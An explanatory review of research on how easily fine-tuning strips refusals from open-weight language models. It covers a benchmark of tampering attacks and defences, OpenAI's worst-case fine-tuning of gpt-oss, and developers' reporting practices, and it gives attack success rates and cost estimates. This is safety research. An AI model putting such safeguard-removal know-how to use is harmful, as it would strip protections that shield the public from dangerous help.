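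Hossain and colleagues scored the results with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, or 7,560 in all. From each set of 40, they kept the trial with the most harmful result, excluding any that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its original value.

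Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, including the five defended ones. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had worst-case scores from 0.86 to 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, from 0.76 to 0.84, so resisting one of them would have left several others that worked about as well. Even harmless fine-tuning made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

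Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning. In a smaller set of trials, LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

Of the defended models, the one protected by TAR had the clearest advantage, with a worst-case StrongREJECT harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's. But before any attack, it got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. StrongREJECT scores also depend on how specific and convincing the answers are, so TAR may have lowered the harmfulness score partly by making the model worse at answering anything. CRL, a defence related to circuit breaking, kept the model's knowledge intact but lowered the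 worst-case score only from 0.88 to 0.87.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models themselves, creating 21 more defended models. Four of the defences, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, changed the average harmfulness score after harmful tampering by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but the average harmfulness score still reached at least 0.70. This comparison favours the attacker, who had 40 trials against each model while the defences kept the settings from their original papers. But when Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, full-strength LoRA attacks still raised the harmfulness score to at least 0.82.

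These tests show that a successful attack exists for every model, but not how many training steps it takes. They also measure only refusal. Hossain and colleagues say their software could test models that lack the hazardous knowledge, but they didn't test any.

### What the utility limit prevents

When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on how much utility a model could lose, full fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model would look dangerous on a test of refusals, although it might be too damaged to give useful help. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% also raised harmfulness scores, especially for two small Qwen models.

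The limit is approximate because each MMLU-Pro score came from 560 questions. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% loss is 4.5 points, about twice the score's standard error. Since the search keeps the most harmful of many trials, some of the selected models may have lost a little more than the limit allows.

A single benchmark also doesn't cover everything an attacker might need. Hossain and colleagues found that when the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for programming, mathematics, conversation and following instructions usually fell by that much too. The limit on MMLU-Pro losses therefore catches much of the damage to other skills, but we can't tell from this how often a model stays within the limit and still loses its ability to write code.

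### Opposite patterns in Llama and Qwen

Developers usually release a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, alongside a version with further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the Qwen3 family, this *post-training* seemed to make the model harder to corrupt. After harmful tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its base model. The worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern at three other model sizes.

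In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models usually ended up more harmful than their base models. The difference was largest at one billion parameters and very small at three and eight billion.

The separate parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain the contrast. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base models and gave worse answers when they did comply. The post-trained and base Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers. Llama's post-training apparently made the model better at answering, which also helped the attacker, rather than making its refusals easier to remove.

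We can't tell what in Qwen's post-training made the difference, because the details of its safety training aren't public. The results do show that post-training doesn't consistently make models harder or easier to corrupt.

### Claimed steps, outside tests and costs

Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. For example, re-tests led TAR's developers to lower their claim from 5,000 steps to "hundreds". Casper and colleagues add that defences which last longer usually remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

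They also doubt that thousands of steps would be much of a barrier, because that much training might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The 10,000-step attack on the models trained with filtered data supports their cost estimate, at about $17 per thousand steps. Each thousand steps took well over an hour, which is longer than they estimated, but steps on shorter texts would have been faster.

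The attack costs more on larger models. Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token (Thinking Machines, *Inkling Model Card*, 2026). That is about six times as many active parameters as the filtered models have, so the same attack on Inkling would cost about $1,000 if the cost grew only with the amount of arithmetic. The real cost would probably be higher, because the standard version of Inkling needs at least two terabytes of GPU memory just to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

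These estimates leave out the cost of finding good training data and people who know how to use it. Data is a minor obstacle to removing refusals. Tse and colleagues cite work in which the protected model itself generated the harmful examples needed to undo its safety training. Data could be the largest expense in teaching a model knowledge it lacks, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier this is.

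### OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods, and didn't release the resulting models.

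Researchers first trained an open-weight model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its score on a test of general scientific reasoning held up. They then trained versions of the model to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

The biology version scored much higher on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of its extra training targeted that skill.

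The cybersecurity version hardly improved. The original model never refused in these tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Without hints, both versions failed every exercise that required a series of steps through a simulated computer network. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on security problems didn't fix.

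OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer before release. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even its own well-equipped team had not reached that level. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

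The comparison with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level, was also fairly reassuring. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four external tests, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The study also casts some doubt on partial filtering of training data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After both had learned to comply, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly in their experiments and found a clear effect. Halving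 the biology texts may leave a model with enough to learn the subject, but the two OpenAI models could differ in other ways that affect their scores.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better than they did. Their training data were limited, their tools were basic, and they didn't try adding back the documents that had been filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the other open models. Doing so would probably have raised those models' scores too, so the conclusion that gpt-oss added little is a cautious one.

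The independent evaluator METR (2025) reviewed the plan and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. The review had a narrow scope, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the fine-tuned model's scores but can't tell how close they were to the level that would have stopped the release.

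Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker would succeed in removing gpt-oss's refusals and tested what the model could then do, so their results don't measure how hard the model was to corrupt. For a refusal-based safeguard, this is the more useful test because its result doesn't depend on the safeguard holding. The result does become outdated, however, because a series of releases can add up to a dangerous capability even if each adds little to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and expect that, if progress continues, even small open models could reach the High level.

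### Which developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported any tampering tests. Six of the ten developers described, at least briefly, how they had selected training data for safety, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

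Before releasing Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests. The company reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that the altered models gave no new help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and remained comparable to existing open models. It also says that it can't treat refusal as a durable safeguard.

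Thinking Machines' reports are much less detailed than OpenAI's. Neither the Inkling card nor the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the altered models. Without the scores or details of the training, a reader can't judge whether a stronger attempt would have found more. The company also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, one of which tested it for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and weapons.

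Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then offered it more widely through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe this release but don't say whether those evaluations included fine-tuning. Staged access lets a developer discover problems while it can still withdraw the model, but once the weights are public, the safeguards are open to the same attacks as those of any other open-weight model.

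Developers still have no common rule for what to test or publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card on which developers would state whether testing had confirmed that fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards and, if known, how little extra training weakens them. This would help people who plan to fine-tune a model for harmless purposes decide whether to test its safeguards again afterwards.

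### Casual and accidental removal

A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker might still stop people who tamper casually or by accident. Hossain and colleagues found some support for this when they weakened their LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data. After they tuned the defences against this weaker attack, Booster lowered the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The reductions were smaller on other models, from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on Llama-3-8B and from 0.39 to 0.22 for a version of TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences still reduced performance, with Booster lowering Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by eight points, for example.

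Even partial protection against accidentally weakening a model's safeguards is useful, because these accidents happen separately to each user. A defence that prevented half of them would halve the number of models affected. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes doesn't want to remove its refusals, so it won't look for a way round the defence. CRL gave some protection of this kind, lowering the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

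People can casually misuse an altered model without having altered it themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Safeguards that almost no user could remove therefore give little protection if one capable person removes them and shares the weights. Making them harder to remove may still delay the first altered copy, which could give defenders some time to prepare.

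Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally restore knowledge that an edit has only suppressed, which can't happen if the model never had that knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods.

But someone can also restore missing knowledge and share the result, even without meaning any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains an open model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. Anyone who downloaded that model would get the added knowledge without finding the data or paying for the training. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss didn't cover this case because it assumed an attacker with fewer resources.
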